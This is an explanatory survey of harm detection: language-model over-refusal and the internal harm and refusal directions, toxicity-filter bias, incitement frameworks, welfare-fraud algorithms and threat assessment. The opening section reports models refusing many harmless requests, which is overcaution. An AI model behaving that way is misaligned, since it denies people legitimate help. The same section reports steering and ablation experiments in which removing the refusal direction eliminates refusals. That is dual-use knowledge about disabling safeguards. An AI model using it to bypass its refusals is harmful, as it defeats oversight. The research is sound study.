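Training had a similar effect. Wu and colleagues trained the same model on 4,000 examples that reason about consequences, then tested it on harmful requests that sound harmless and harmless requests that sound harmful. The share of harmful requests it answered fell from 61% to 17%, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 26% to 53%. J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused, therefore rose from 0.13 to 0.30. Training on the same pool of prompts gave a J of about 0.26 with ordinary safety reasoning and 0.16 with no reasoning. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on safety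 reasoning in general, and the focus on consequences added only a little.

More reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The version of Qwen3-30B that reasons at length before answering refused 57% of harmless requests with alarming backgrounds, compared with 38% for the ordinary version. It answered 18% of the harmful requests that sounded plain, only slightly fewer than the ordinary version's 20%.

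Wu and colleagues also found evidence that complicates their own explanation. They trained a probe on the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B, which processes text in a series of layers, using only requests whose tone and potential harm matched. They then tested the probe on requests where the two didn't match. It separated harmful questions from harmless ones almost perfectly in the middle layers, but did worse in the early and late layers. The model therefore contained information about the question itself that its answers did not consistently reflect. It is less certain that this information concerned consequences, because Wang and colleagues found that probes can rely on sentence structure.

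### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

A more direct way to find out what internal activity does is to change it. At each point in a text, a model's activity is a long list of numbers. Researchers average these lists over many harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones:

harmfulness direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

They can then add this direction to the model's activity while it processes a harmless request, a technique called steering. Researchers had already used similar methods to find a direction that controls refusal, and they often assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

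Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that language models represent harmfulness and refusal along distinct internal directions. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without reversing its assessment of harm. They also found that a model may refuse an instruction it internally assesses as harmless. Teaching the model more about harm would not address this fault, which arises after the model has assessed the instruction correctly.

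Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined this separation across eleven categories of harm in three small open models. They calculated a direction for each category and one for harm in general, then removed the general part from each category:

category-specific part = category direction − its component along the general harm direction

The researchers steered the models with what remained as they processed 100 harmless prompts. In one experiment, the researchers asked the models whether each prompt could cause harm. In another, they counted how many prompts the models refused.

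In all three models, categories that had a stronger effect on harm assessments usually had a stronger effect on refusals too. The rank correlations within the models were between 0.81 and 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. There were exceptions in Qwen2.5-7B. The part specific to hate, harassment and violence raised the share of prompts assessed as harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but made the model refuse only 1.0% of prompts. The part specific to illegal activity raised harmful assessments by only 5.1 points, but made the model refuse 7.1% of prompts.

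*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested which information refusal depends on by swapping parts of the internal activity of OLMo-3, an open model, between the two requests in each of 42 matched pairs and measuring how much its response changed. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping a wider set of directions related to morality, while the model's moral judgments depended on much more of that set. Removing the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the score for moral judgment (0.73, compared with 0.75). Refusal in Llama appeared to depend on broader moral content, and the result for Qwen was unclear.

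In several open models, refusal is connected to an internal signal of harm, which is evidence that these models don't respond only to wording. The connection is loose enough to cause mistakes. No one has shown that it exists in the largest commercial models, where a separate classifier may also decide whether to refuse.

An internal signal of harm can still differ from an assessment of capacity, because the signal depends on the examples researchers use to find it. One of Park and colleagues' pairs contains two requests for a plan to grow a crop in a hidden indoor operation, one for illegal cannabis and the other for heirloom tomatoes. Much of the advice would be the same for both crops, so a direction calculated from such pairs may reflect the purpose stated in a request more than what the answer would enable somebody to do.

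## Can a content filter tell offensive words from words that can cause harm?

A message on a social network can cause harm directly, as when a slur humiliates or frightens its target, or indirectly, as when a rumour persuades readers to attack their neighbours. Content filters have mostly learned to recognise offensive language, which is a reasonable guide to direct harm but a poor guide to incitement.

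### What a toxicity score means

A toxicity classifier learns to predict the ratings that paid workers gave to comments. The best-known is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) tests two Perspective models and defines toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that would make someone want to leave a conversation. Perspective's score is the likelihood that a reader will see a comment as toxic, according to *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a comparison of commercial filters.

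A score of 0.9 therefore predicts that most readers would call the comment toxic. It does not mean that the comment is extremely toxic, and it does not estimate what anyone might do after reading it. The platform chooses a threshold, such as 0.7, and removes or reviews comments that score higher. Google is now retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to language models that read a written policy along with each message.

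### Group names and dialect

Early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless comments that named a minority. *SS-BERT* (2021) reports that Dixon and colleagues (2018) traced this to the training data, in which words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appeared much more often in toxic comments than in others. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) uses the same data, just under 130,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Dixon and colleagues balanced the data by adding harmless comments that contained the same words. This remedy requires developers to know in advance which words will cause false alarms.

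Errors over dialect are harder to correct with a word list. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) compared Perspective's scores for phrases with the same meaning. "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday", an inoffensive equivalent in African American English, scored 95%.

They also trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that paid workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among tweets the workers had not labelled offensive, it wrongly called 46% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. The workers had tended to label tweets in the dialect offensive, but the classifier exaggerated their bias by flagging tweets that they had not. Its overall accuracy concealed the problem, since it was higher for African American English (94%)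 than for the other group (88%), probably because so many of the tweets in that dialect had been labelled offensive.

Information about the writer changed people's judgments of the same words. When workers saw only the text of tweets in African American English, they judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect and to 30.1% when they drew attention to the writer's likely race. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may simply have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

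*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets of tweets. Insults between friends cause similar errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts a 2021 study in which many accounts belonging to prominent American drag queens scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

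### Quoting hate and opposing it

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote *HateCheck*, a set of tests to find out which kinds of sentence a filter gets wrong. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, then built 29 tests containing 3,728 short sentences. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other eleven contain harmless sentences that resemble them, including replies that quote hate to condemn it. The table gives the share of sentences that two commercial filters classified correctly.

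| Type of sentence | Correct label | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly expresses hatred of a group | Hateful | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Demeans a group without slurs or swearing | Hateful | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Swears without attacking anyone | Harmless | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Uses a slur as a member of the group might | Harmless | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Quotes hate to condemn it | Harmless | 15.6% | 79.8% |
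| Rejects a hateful idea ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Perspective distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing, so it was doing more than matching words. But it flagged most statements opposing hate as hateful. SiftNinja did well on many harmless sentences because it flagged so little. Across all the tests, Youden's J was about 0.38 for Perspective and −0.04 for SiftNinja, which is slightly worse than flagging at random.

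Newer filters do better, at least in English. Sabadin and colleagues ran five openly available systems on HateCheck and its counterparts in ten other languages. They compared how the systems handled harmless lookalikes and hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swearing. In English, a list of offensive words flagged 53% of the lookalikes and missed 61% of the hate. Qwen3Guard-8B, a language model that screens chatbot conversations, flagged 26% and missed 9%, for a J of about 0.65. PolyGuard, another such model, missed only 1% of the hate but flagged 61% of the lookalikes.

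The improvement did not carry over to every language. Qwen3Guard-8B missed 63% of this kind of hate in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters, with a J below 0.1 in both. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that sells online safety software, and they tested both models outside their intended task, which is judging requests to chatbots. Even so, a platform that relied on such a model would protect its Arabic speakers much less than its English speakers.

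Slurs that people use within their own group remain difficult for filters to judge. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model moderators on 300 posts labelled by members of the groups concerned. Agreement between the models and these annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One model, WildGuard, flagged every friendly use as harmful. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models, because the annotators' question began "Suppose the author is in-group", while the models were not told to assume this.

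Test sentences do not show how a filter would perform on ordinary posts, where hate is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, chosen to represent eight languages and four countries. On average across the languages, 0.29% were hateful. Every classifier tested either missed much of the hate or flagged many harmless tweets. GPT-5.1 caught most of the hateful tweets, but only a small share of the tweets it flagged were hateful. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best conventional classifiers rated most hateful, 38% were merely offensive, with swearing or aggression but no attack on a protected group.

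### Evidence of war crimes

Filters for extremist material have a similar problem with video. Footage of a killing may attract recruits when an armed group posts it, but an investigator can use the same footage to identify the killers. Human Rights Watch's 2020 report *Video Unavailable* quotes YouTube as saying it uses machine learning to find and remove violent, hateful and extremist content.

Human Rights Watch found that 11% of the social media evidence cited in its reports since 2007 had vanished, according to The Economist (2020). The Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of atrocities, estimated that 21% of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had catalogued, more than 350,000, were no longer available. Almost 12% of its roughly one million tweets were also gone. These figures count everything that disappeared, including anything users deleted themselves, so they do not measure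 how much the filters removed.

A platform can stop a video from spreading without destroying it. In *Social media platforms remove war crimes evidence* (2020), Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms remove content that incites violence, but asks them to archive it for investigators. The footage would then no longer be able to recruit the public, but investigators could still use it as evidence.

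### Incitement without offensive words

A filter that recognised hateful language perfectly would still miss some incitement. The Dangerous Speech Project, which studies speech that makes violence between groups more likely, points out that hate speech often inspires no violence, and that speech that does inspire violence may appeal to fear instead of hatred.

Its practical guide gives examples of coded language. In Kenya in 2008, radio broadcasts urged members of the Kalenjin ethnic group to "clear the weeds", meaning their Kikuyu rivals. After the Rwandan genocide, an international tribunal convicted two radio executives and a newspaper editor, and much of the trial concerned ambiguous language rather than open calls to kill. A filter that treated "weeds" as suspicious would also flag ordinary messages about gardening.

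A message can have the capacity to cause harm even if it contains no slur and its sender means no harm. Mobs in India lynched 33 people after false rumours about child traffickers, and people often pass on frightening messages because they believe them. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) warns that a false rumour of an attack can make violence seem like self-defence, even if nobody intended that result.

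These examples all come from places where violence followed, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was at the time. Similar rhetoric must often lead to no violence. According to the guide, one can rarely know whether speech caused violence, and any judgment of its danger is an educated guess.

### Judging a message in its setting

Two frameworks help people make that guess. Both mainly cover speech that moves an audience to act. Judging a threat that someone means to carry out personally requires other evidence.

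The United Nations' *Rabat Plan of Action* proposes six tests for deciding whether incitement is serious enough to be a crime. They cover the context, the speaker, the speaker's intent, the content and form of the message, its extent, and the likelihood of harm, including how soon harm might follow. A statement has to meet all six, according to a summary by ICLRS (2022), a centre for law and religion studies. Media Defence's *Module 6*, a training guide on hate speech, says that to meet the intent test, the speaker must have advocated hatred and incited others, rather than just passed something on.

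Benesch's framework has five elements: the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. An analyst considers how much each adds to the danger, then asks whether the message would make people more likely to commit or condone violence. The answer is a matter of degree. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary. Because the speaker's intent is not one of the elements, the framework estimates only capacity. The Rabat tests require both capacity and intent, as one would expect of a standard for punishing people.

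An invented case shows how much the setting matters. Two communities in a valley fought last year, and members of one call the other "weeds". On the same evening, an unknown account and a local militia leader both post "Tomorrow we clear the weeds from the valley."

| Rabat test | Unknown account | Militia leader |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Recent fighting between the communities | The same |
| Speaker | Nobody knows who it is | Commands 300 armed men |
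| Intent | Unclear, and the writer may be a farmer | Strong evidence: he has used the word for the other community in speeches |
| Content and form | A coded call to act, with a date | The same |
| Extent | 12 followers | 80,000 followers, and local radio repeats it |
| Likelihood | Low, as nobody is waiting for instructions | High, as his men are gathering at the bridge |

The militia leader's post probably meets all six tests. The unknown account's post fails at least the speaker, extent and likelihood tests. A classifier that reads only the text must give both posts the same score, probably a low one because the sentence contains nothing offensive.

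The assessment of a post can change even if its words don't. If thousands of people in the valley shared the unknown account's post, its extent would increase, and perhaps the likelihood of harm would too. Under Benesch's framework, the post would carry some weight even before that, because the audience is already primed for violence and an unknown speaker can still be dangerous. Platforms can also act before a post amounts to a crime, by limiting its spread without deleting it.

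### Can platforms do this at scale?

Nobody can assess every post in this way. At five minutes each, reviewing the 375 million public tweets posted on the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied would take about 31 million hours. Reviewers would also need to understand the local language, culture and politics in depth, according to UNHCR's *Hate speech severity assessment*, a guide based on the Rabat tests.

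Platforms can instead use a classifier to decide what people review first. Although the classifiers that Tonneau and colleagues tested could not reliably separate hateful tweets from others, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The researchers simulated a system in which reviewers started with tweets that scored high for hate and were already attracting attention ten minutes after posting. Preventing 80% of users' engagement with hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's worldwide revenue. With the number of moderators Twitter reported, the system would have prevented only about a quarter of engagement with hateful tweets, on average, across six languages.

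Twitter's actual moderation seems to have depended little on how severe a tweet was. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and those that called for violence were no more likely to be gone than the rest. But the main comparison included only 60 tweets that called for violence, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

The simulation suggests that platforms could afford human review of openly hateful posts that reach many people. Human review looks less promising for coded incitement, because a classifier that scores "weeds" as harmless would put the militia leader's post far down the queue. A platform could also have people who know the region read everything that leaders of armed groups post there. That would catch the militia leader's post but not a rumour that spreads among thousands of ordinary users.

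Language models might take over some of the contextual judgment, but there is little evidence so far of how well they would do it. Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a definition of hate speech and the text of each tweet. Chance and Chang added definitions of friendly and hostile uses of slurs to their prompts, which brought some models closer to the human labels and made others worse. The models' explanations also started to repeat the wording of the definitions, whichever label the models chose. Neither team told the models who was speaking to whom, or what had recently happened between the groups.

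Models that had this information might do considerably better, as people did when Sap and colleagues told them about a writer's dialect. But to collect it, platforms would have to analyse more of people's ordinary private conversations, a risk that Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal to judge behaviour instead of vocabulary. Some of the most important facts, such as whether the militia leader's men have gathered at the bridge, may not be on the platform.

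## What do fraud detectors find when they look for dishonesty?

Fraud screens have an advantage over content filters because financial transactions leave records that people can check. But those records rarely show whether a person lied. A fraud flag can mean any of four things, and establishing each one requires different evidence.

| What the flag may mean | Example from an unemployment benefit | Evidence that would establish it |
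|---|---|---|
| Data mismatch | An employer reports wages for a week in which the claimant reported none | Two records that disagree |
| Honest error | The claimant reported take-home pay instead of pay before tax | The correct figures and a plausible account of the mistake |
| Deliberate deception | The claimant hid a job | Signs that the claimant knew the truth and misstated it |
| Serious loss | The agency overpaid $4,000, not $4 | The amount |

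Computers are good at finding mismatches and adding up losses, but neither shows that someone intended to deceive. An honest mistake can cost an agency far more than a deliberate lie. Agencies in Michigan and the Netherlands nevertheless treated such findings as proof of deception.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From late 2013 until August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided many cases of suspected unemployment fraud without human involvement. One of its main errors came from how the agency compared wages with claims. People claim benefits by the week, but many employers reported wages by the quarter, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly over its weeks.

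Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. She truthfully reports no wages for those weeks. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which averages $500 a week over 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 a week while claiming benefits. The mismatch comes entirely from the averaging, which the US Department of Labor later disallowed.

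In a reply to auditors about claims made during the pandemic, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said MiDAS could record an overpayment and a fraud penalty, and could also send the claimant a questionnaire about a conflict and possible intentional misrepresentation. A questionnaire can produce evidence of intent only if the claimant receives it and somebody weighs the answer.

The often-quoted figure that 93% of MiDAS's fraud findings were wrong comes from an early review of some of the cases. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that review when the system's total was 53,633 cases. The state's final figures, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

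| How the agency originally decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed | Fraud findings upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 15% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 56% |

The state reversed about 70% of the findings across both groups. Investigators were wrong much less often than the computer alone, though they may have received different kinds of cases. They were still wrong in more than 40% of cases.

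Some claimants whose fraud findings were reversed had probably committed fraud, because the agency reversed findings that relied on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. The review also covered only people whom MiDAS had accused, so it gives the system's precision but not its recall.

The state gave two different explanations for the reversed fraud findings. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributed 72% of 6,872 reversals to averaged wages. The final announcement instead attributed most reversals to cases in which claimants had been overpaid without intending fraud. The cases reviewed at each stage may have differed. Neither explanation supports a finding of deception. Under the first, many claimants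 may have owed nothing, while under the second, most of them owed money because of an error.

A state fund that includes penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. After the review, the state began refunding $20.8 million.

Some claimants also sued over seized wages and tax refunds. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class action to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud*, 2022). In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The state's review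 had covered allegations against 49,910 people.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance, and the tax authority calculates the final amount afterwards. A parent whose income turns out higher than expected may have to repay some of the benefit, so mismatches between the advance and the final amount are a normal result of the scheme's design.

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began scoring applications with a "risk classification model", trained on earlier cases to identify applications that were likely to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and that people without it received higher scores. The authority suspended payments to parents with high scores, and an official then reviewed each case without seeing what had produced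 the score.

The model estimated the risk of inaccuracy, but the authority's rules let officials treat inaccuracy as dishonesty and label a parent a fraudster for even a minor error. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid. If a parent labelled a fraudster had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the authority recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking. These parents could no longer repay in instalments.

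Under the €3,000 rule, officials treated the size of a debt as evidence of intent, which put poorer families at a disadvantage. The benefit covered up to 96% of childcare costs for low-income families and 33.3% for high-income families. Suppose two families each spend €8,000 a year on childcare and forget the same signature, and officials label both as fraudsters. The poorer family has received €7,680 and the richer one about €2,660. If the authority reclaims everything, only the poorer family owes more than €3,000 and is recorded as having acted with intent.

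The authority also had a financial reason to accuse people, because it had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs. Like Michigan's penalty fund, this requirement rewarded officials for collecting money whether or not the accusations were correct.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later compared how the authority had treated parents of foreign and Dutch descent. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, published the results as odds ratios, which divide the odds for parents of foreign descent by the odds for parents of Dutch descent. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In 2014 the ratio was 8.39 for being selected by the risk model and 6.99 for being given the label of intent or gross negligence. If the two groups were the same size and selection was rare, 8.39 would mean that about 89 of every 100 selected parents were of foreign descent.

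These ratios do not adjust for income or how often each group's applications contained errors, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from the citizenship input. The Institute considered them enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination, which the tax authority would have to rebut in individual cases.

The scandal affected tens of thousands of families. Many went into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned in January 2021, and by that summer 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing data on applicants' dual nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. Amnesty International describes the risk model as a small but important part of the scandal. Removing citizenship from the model would have made selection fairer, but under the €3,000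 rule the tax authority would still have recorded intent without evidence.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's city government knew about the childcare scandal when it developed Smart Check, an algorithm for screening welfare applications. Smart Check estimated whether an application was "investigation-worthy" and left an investigator to find out whether it contained an error, a lie or neither. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. Under the existing system, caseworkers chose which applicants to refer for investigation, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing.

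Amsterdam gave several versions of its Smart Check model to journalists, whose findings appear in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as total assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Its designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid indirect clues to them, such as postcodes. They also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual facts.

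The training labels were weaker than the rest of the design. They came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff's labelling was open to interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

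The first version treated Dutch and other nationals differently even though it never saw their nationality. Lighthouse Reports published these rates:

| Measure | Dutch nationals | Other nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

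The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch nationals, while the last suggests a bias against Dutch nationals. Both results are possible because the labels mark a larger share of non-Dutch nationals' applications as deserving investigation. An imperfect model generally cannot equalise all four measures when the groups differ in this way. The rates also imply a Youden's J of only about 0.19 for Dutch nationals and 0.15 for non-Dutch nationals, so the model predicted the labels poorly for both groups.

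The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it reweighted the training data to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, people with non-Western nationalities counted for less and people with Western ones for more. Among the other cases, the reverse was true. In tests, this removed most of the difference.

The city then tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. According to the journalists, it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, reversing the pattern in the first version. Lighthouse Reports suggests the cut-off score was too low, which would explain the extra flags but not the reversal. Some of the reversal may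 have been due to chance, since the pilot was small.

The city's final evaluation, on its research platform Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the test for bias was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

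Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, although the city's tests had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to a biased manual process was also a decision. The caseworkers did not meet the standard the city had set for the algorithm either, but they were not a new source of risk.

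### Risk scores compared with random checks

Agencies can rarely investigate everyone, so they argue for investigating the people most likely to have committed fraud. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published some evidence for this argument. It uses a machine-learning model to screen requests for advances from new claimants of Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. In 2024–25 DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each.

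DWP compared requests that the model rated high-risk with a randomly selected group. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying the risk of fraud. This is much better evidence than a count of frauds caught, because the random group shows what the department would have found without the model. The comparison still depends on officials' decisions about each case, which could be mistaken or affected by knowing that the model had flagged it.

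If flagged requests are three times as likely to be fraudulent as randomly selected ones, most flagged people can still be innocent when fraud is rare. If 1% of randomly selected requests were fraudulent, about 3% of flagged requests would be. If 20% were, about 60% of flagged requests would be. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a flag justifies delaying someone's payment.

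The model's direct savings have been small. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP's most senior official told Parliament the model had saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That figure may leave out people the model deterred from applying fraudulently, and nobody has shown how many there were. Estimated fraud in advances has fallen from as much as £100 million a year to between zero and £60 million, but DWP introduced several other measures over the same period.

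Britain's Independent Monitoring Authority (2026), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the country, examined confidential material about the model. It reported in August that it was satisfied that neither nationality nor anything similar was a risk factor. But Smart Check had also left out nationality and still produced different error rates, so this assurance does not rule out unequal results. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* that the model is "riddled with algorithmic bias".

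In May 2026, the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme) called on the government to stop its current data-driven profiling. The commission's *Principes voor profilering* (2026) says that evidence that profiling adds value is often missing, and recommends checking either everybody or a random selection. One of its examples is the student grants agency, whose fraud checks had mostly targeted students from migrant backgrounds. According to Delta's *Commission*, the government apologised and repaid the fines. It plans to answer the profiling recommendations in its response to the commission's final report.

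Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's work on profiling, says research shows that random sampling is at least as effective as profiling, in the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026). DWP's result contradicts this for at least one system, if effectiveness means frauds found per check. If 1% of all requests are fraudulent, 10,000 random checks would find about 100 frauds, while 10,000 checks selected by DWP's model would find about 300.

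Ghebreab also argues, more convincingly, that governments define success too narrowly when they count only the people they catch. Random checks spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They also find fraud among people whom nobody suspected, so they avoid the selective labels that skewed earlier models. Whether catching 200 more frauds justifies concentrating investigations on certain groups depends on how much those frauds cost and how much the investigations hurt innocent people.

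### Ranking payments by likely loss

A bank that screens payments faces a simpler version of this decision, because it can estimate how much money it might lose. In cost-sensitive detection, a bank ranks cases by both the chance of fraud and the amount at stake:

expected loss = probability of fraud × amount at risk

Suppose a review costs $10, always detects fraud and prevents the whole loss.

| | Chance of fraud | Amount at risk | Expected loss | Expected loss minus cost of review |
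|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small payment | 30% | $20 | $6 | −$4 |
| Large payment | 3% | $5,000 | $150 | $140 |

A screen that ranks payments by suspicion alone would put the $20 payment ahead of the $5,000 one, although reviewing the $20 payment loses money on average. The bank should review a payment when the chance of fraud is greater than the cost of review divided by the amount at risk. If a review costs $10, that threshold is 50% for the $20 payment and 0.2% for the $5,000 one.

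The calculation has the same form as Singer's formula for threats, but uses the amount at risk instead of capability. Unlike the Dutch rule, it keeps the two factors separate. A $5,000 payment deserves more attention than a $20 one because more money is at stake, but its size does not make the customer more likely to be dishonest.

The ranking depends heavily on the estimated probability. If the large payment's true chance of fraud were 0.1% instead of 3%, the expected loss would be $5 and the review would not be worthwhile. Large frauds are rare, so banks have few examples to use in estimating such small probabilities.

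Thieves can also exploit a ranking that treats each payment separately. A thief may first test a stolen card with a $1 purchase. Even if the bank puts the chance of fraud at 60%, the expected loss on the purchase is only 60 cents. But if the card has $3,000 of credit left and a thief would spend it all, the expected loss is $1,800. A thief could also split $5,000 into 250 payments of $20. At a 30% chance of fraud, each payment has an expected loss of $6 and escapes review, though together they have an expected loss of $1,500. The bank can deal with both tactics by estimating how much it could still lose on the whole account.

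Another omission affects innocent people. At a 3% chance of fraud, 97 of every 100 large payments that the bank reviews are legitimate, and each review may delay somebody's money. The bank can include this harm in the calculation:

value of review = expected loss − cost of review − (probability of no fraud × harm to an innocent person)

For the large payment, the value falls to zero when the harm reaches about $144. A business with plenty of cash may hardly notice a day's delay, but a poor family whose benefits stop for a month may fall behind on rent and borrow at high interest. The agency that stopped the payments bears none of those costs, so its ranking will omit them unless the agency adds them.

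## Do violent words show who can carry out an attack?

Someone who reads a threat of violence usually doesn't know whether the writer has a gun, lives near the target or has done anything besides write, whereas a bank that screens a payment knows how much money is at risk. Police officers and psychologists have worked on this problem for decades and call the work threat assessment. AI companies now face it too, because some people describe violent plans to chatbots.

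### Making a threat and posing one

In *Threat Assessment*, Fein, Vossekuil and Holden (1995) drew on US Secret Service experience to distinguish making a threat from posing one. People make threats for many reasons, only some of which involve "intention or capacity" to commit violence. Some people who make threats also pose one, but many do not, and some people who pose a threat never make one.

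At a protest in Massachusetts in 1993, a man called the killer of an abortion doctor a hero. The man had not said he would hurt anybody, but the leader of the protest was worried enough to tell a police officer. Prosecutors later charged the man with shooting people at two clinics in December 1994, killing two and wounding five. Many people who admire a killer never attack anyone, so his words seem like a clear warning only in hindsight.

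Investigators are therefore advised to look for behaviour connected with an attack, such as taking an interest in particular targets, following them, obtaining weapons or practising with them. They also study how well the person knows the target's routine and whether the target has any security. Much of this work assesses capacity, because weapons and practice are evidence of means and skill, and the target's routine and security affect opportunity. The U.S. Secret Service's *National Threat Assessment Center* page describes the aim as finding people with "the interest and ability to mount attacks".

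In Police Chief Magazine's *Reporting Criteria for Detecting Violent Intent*, Stephen Weston and Frederick Calhoun describe six steps in a planned attack. A person develops a grievance, decides that only violence can resolve it, researches and plans an attack, prepares for it, gets past the target's security and attacks. The first two steps concern intent. From the third step on, the person is also acquiring capacity.

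Most behaviour along this path is legal, and any one sign may mean nothing by itself. Target practice is an ordinary hobby, but it looks more worrying when someone with a grudge is shooting at a photograph of the person he blames. The University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Review of Recent Trends in Behavioral Threat Assessment* (2025) recommends judging how much effort a person puts into a grievance, which means looking beyond a single communication. A chat monitor processes only communications, so it can't detect a purchase or a visit to the target unless the user mentions it.

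The Secret Service's approach grew out of a study of 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. Fein and Vossekuil (2000) turned the study into guidance for local police in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations*. A study of attackers can show what they did beforehand, but finding out how many harmless people do the same things requires a comparison group.

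### How well do warning behaviours work?

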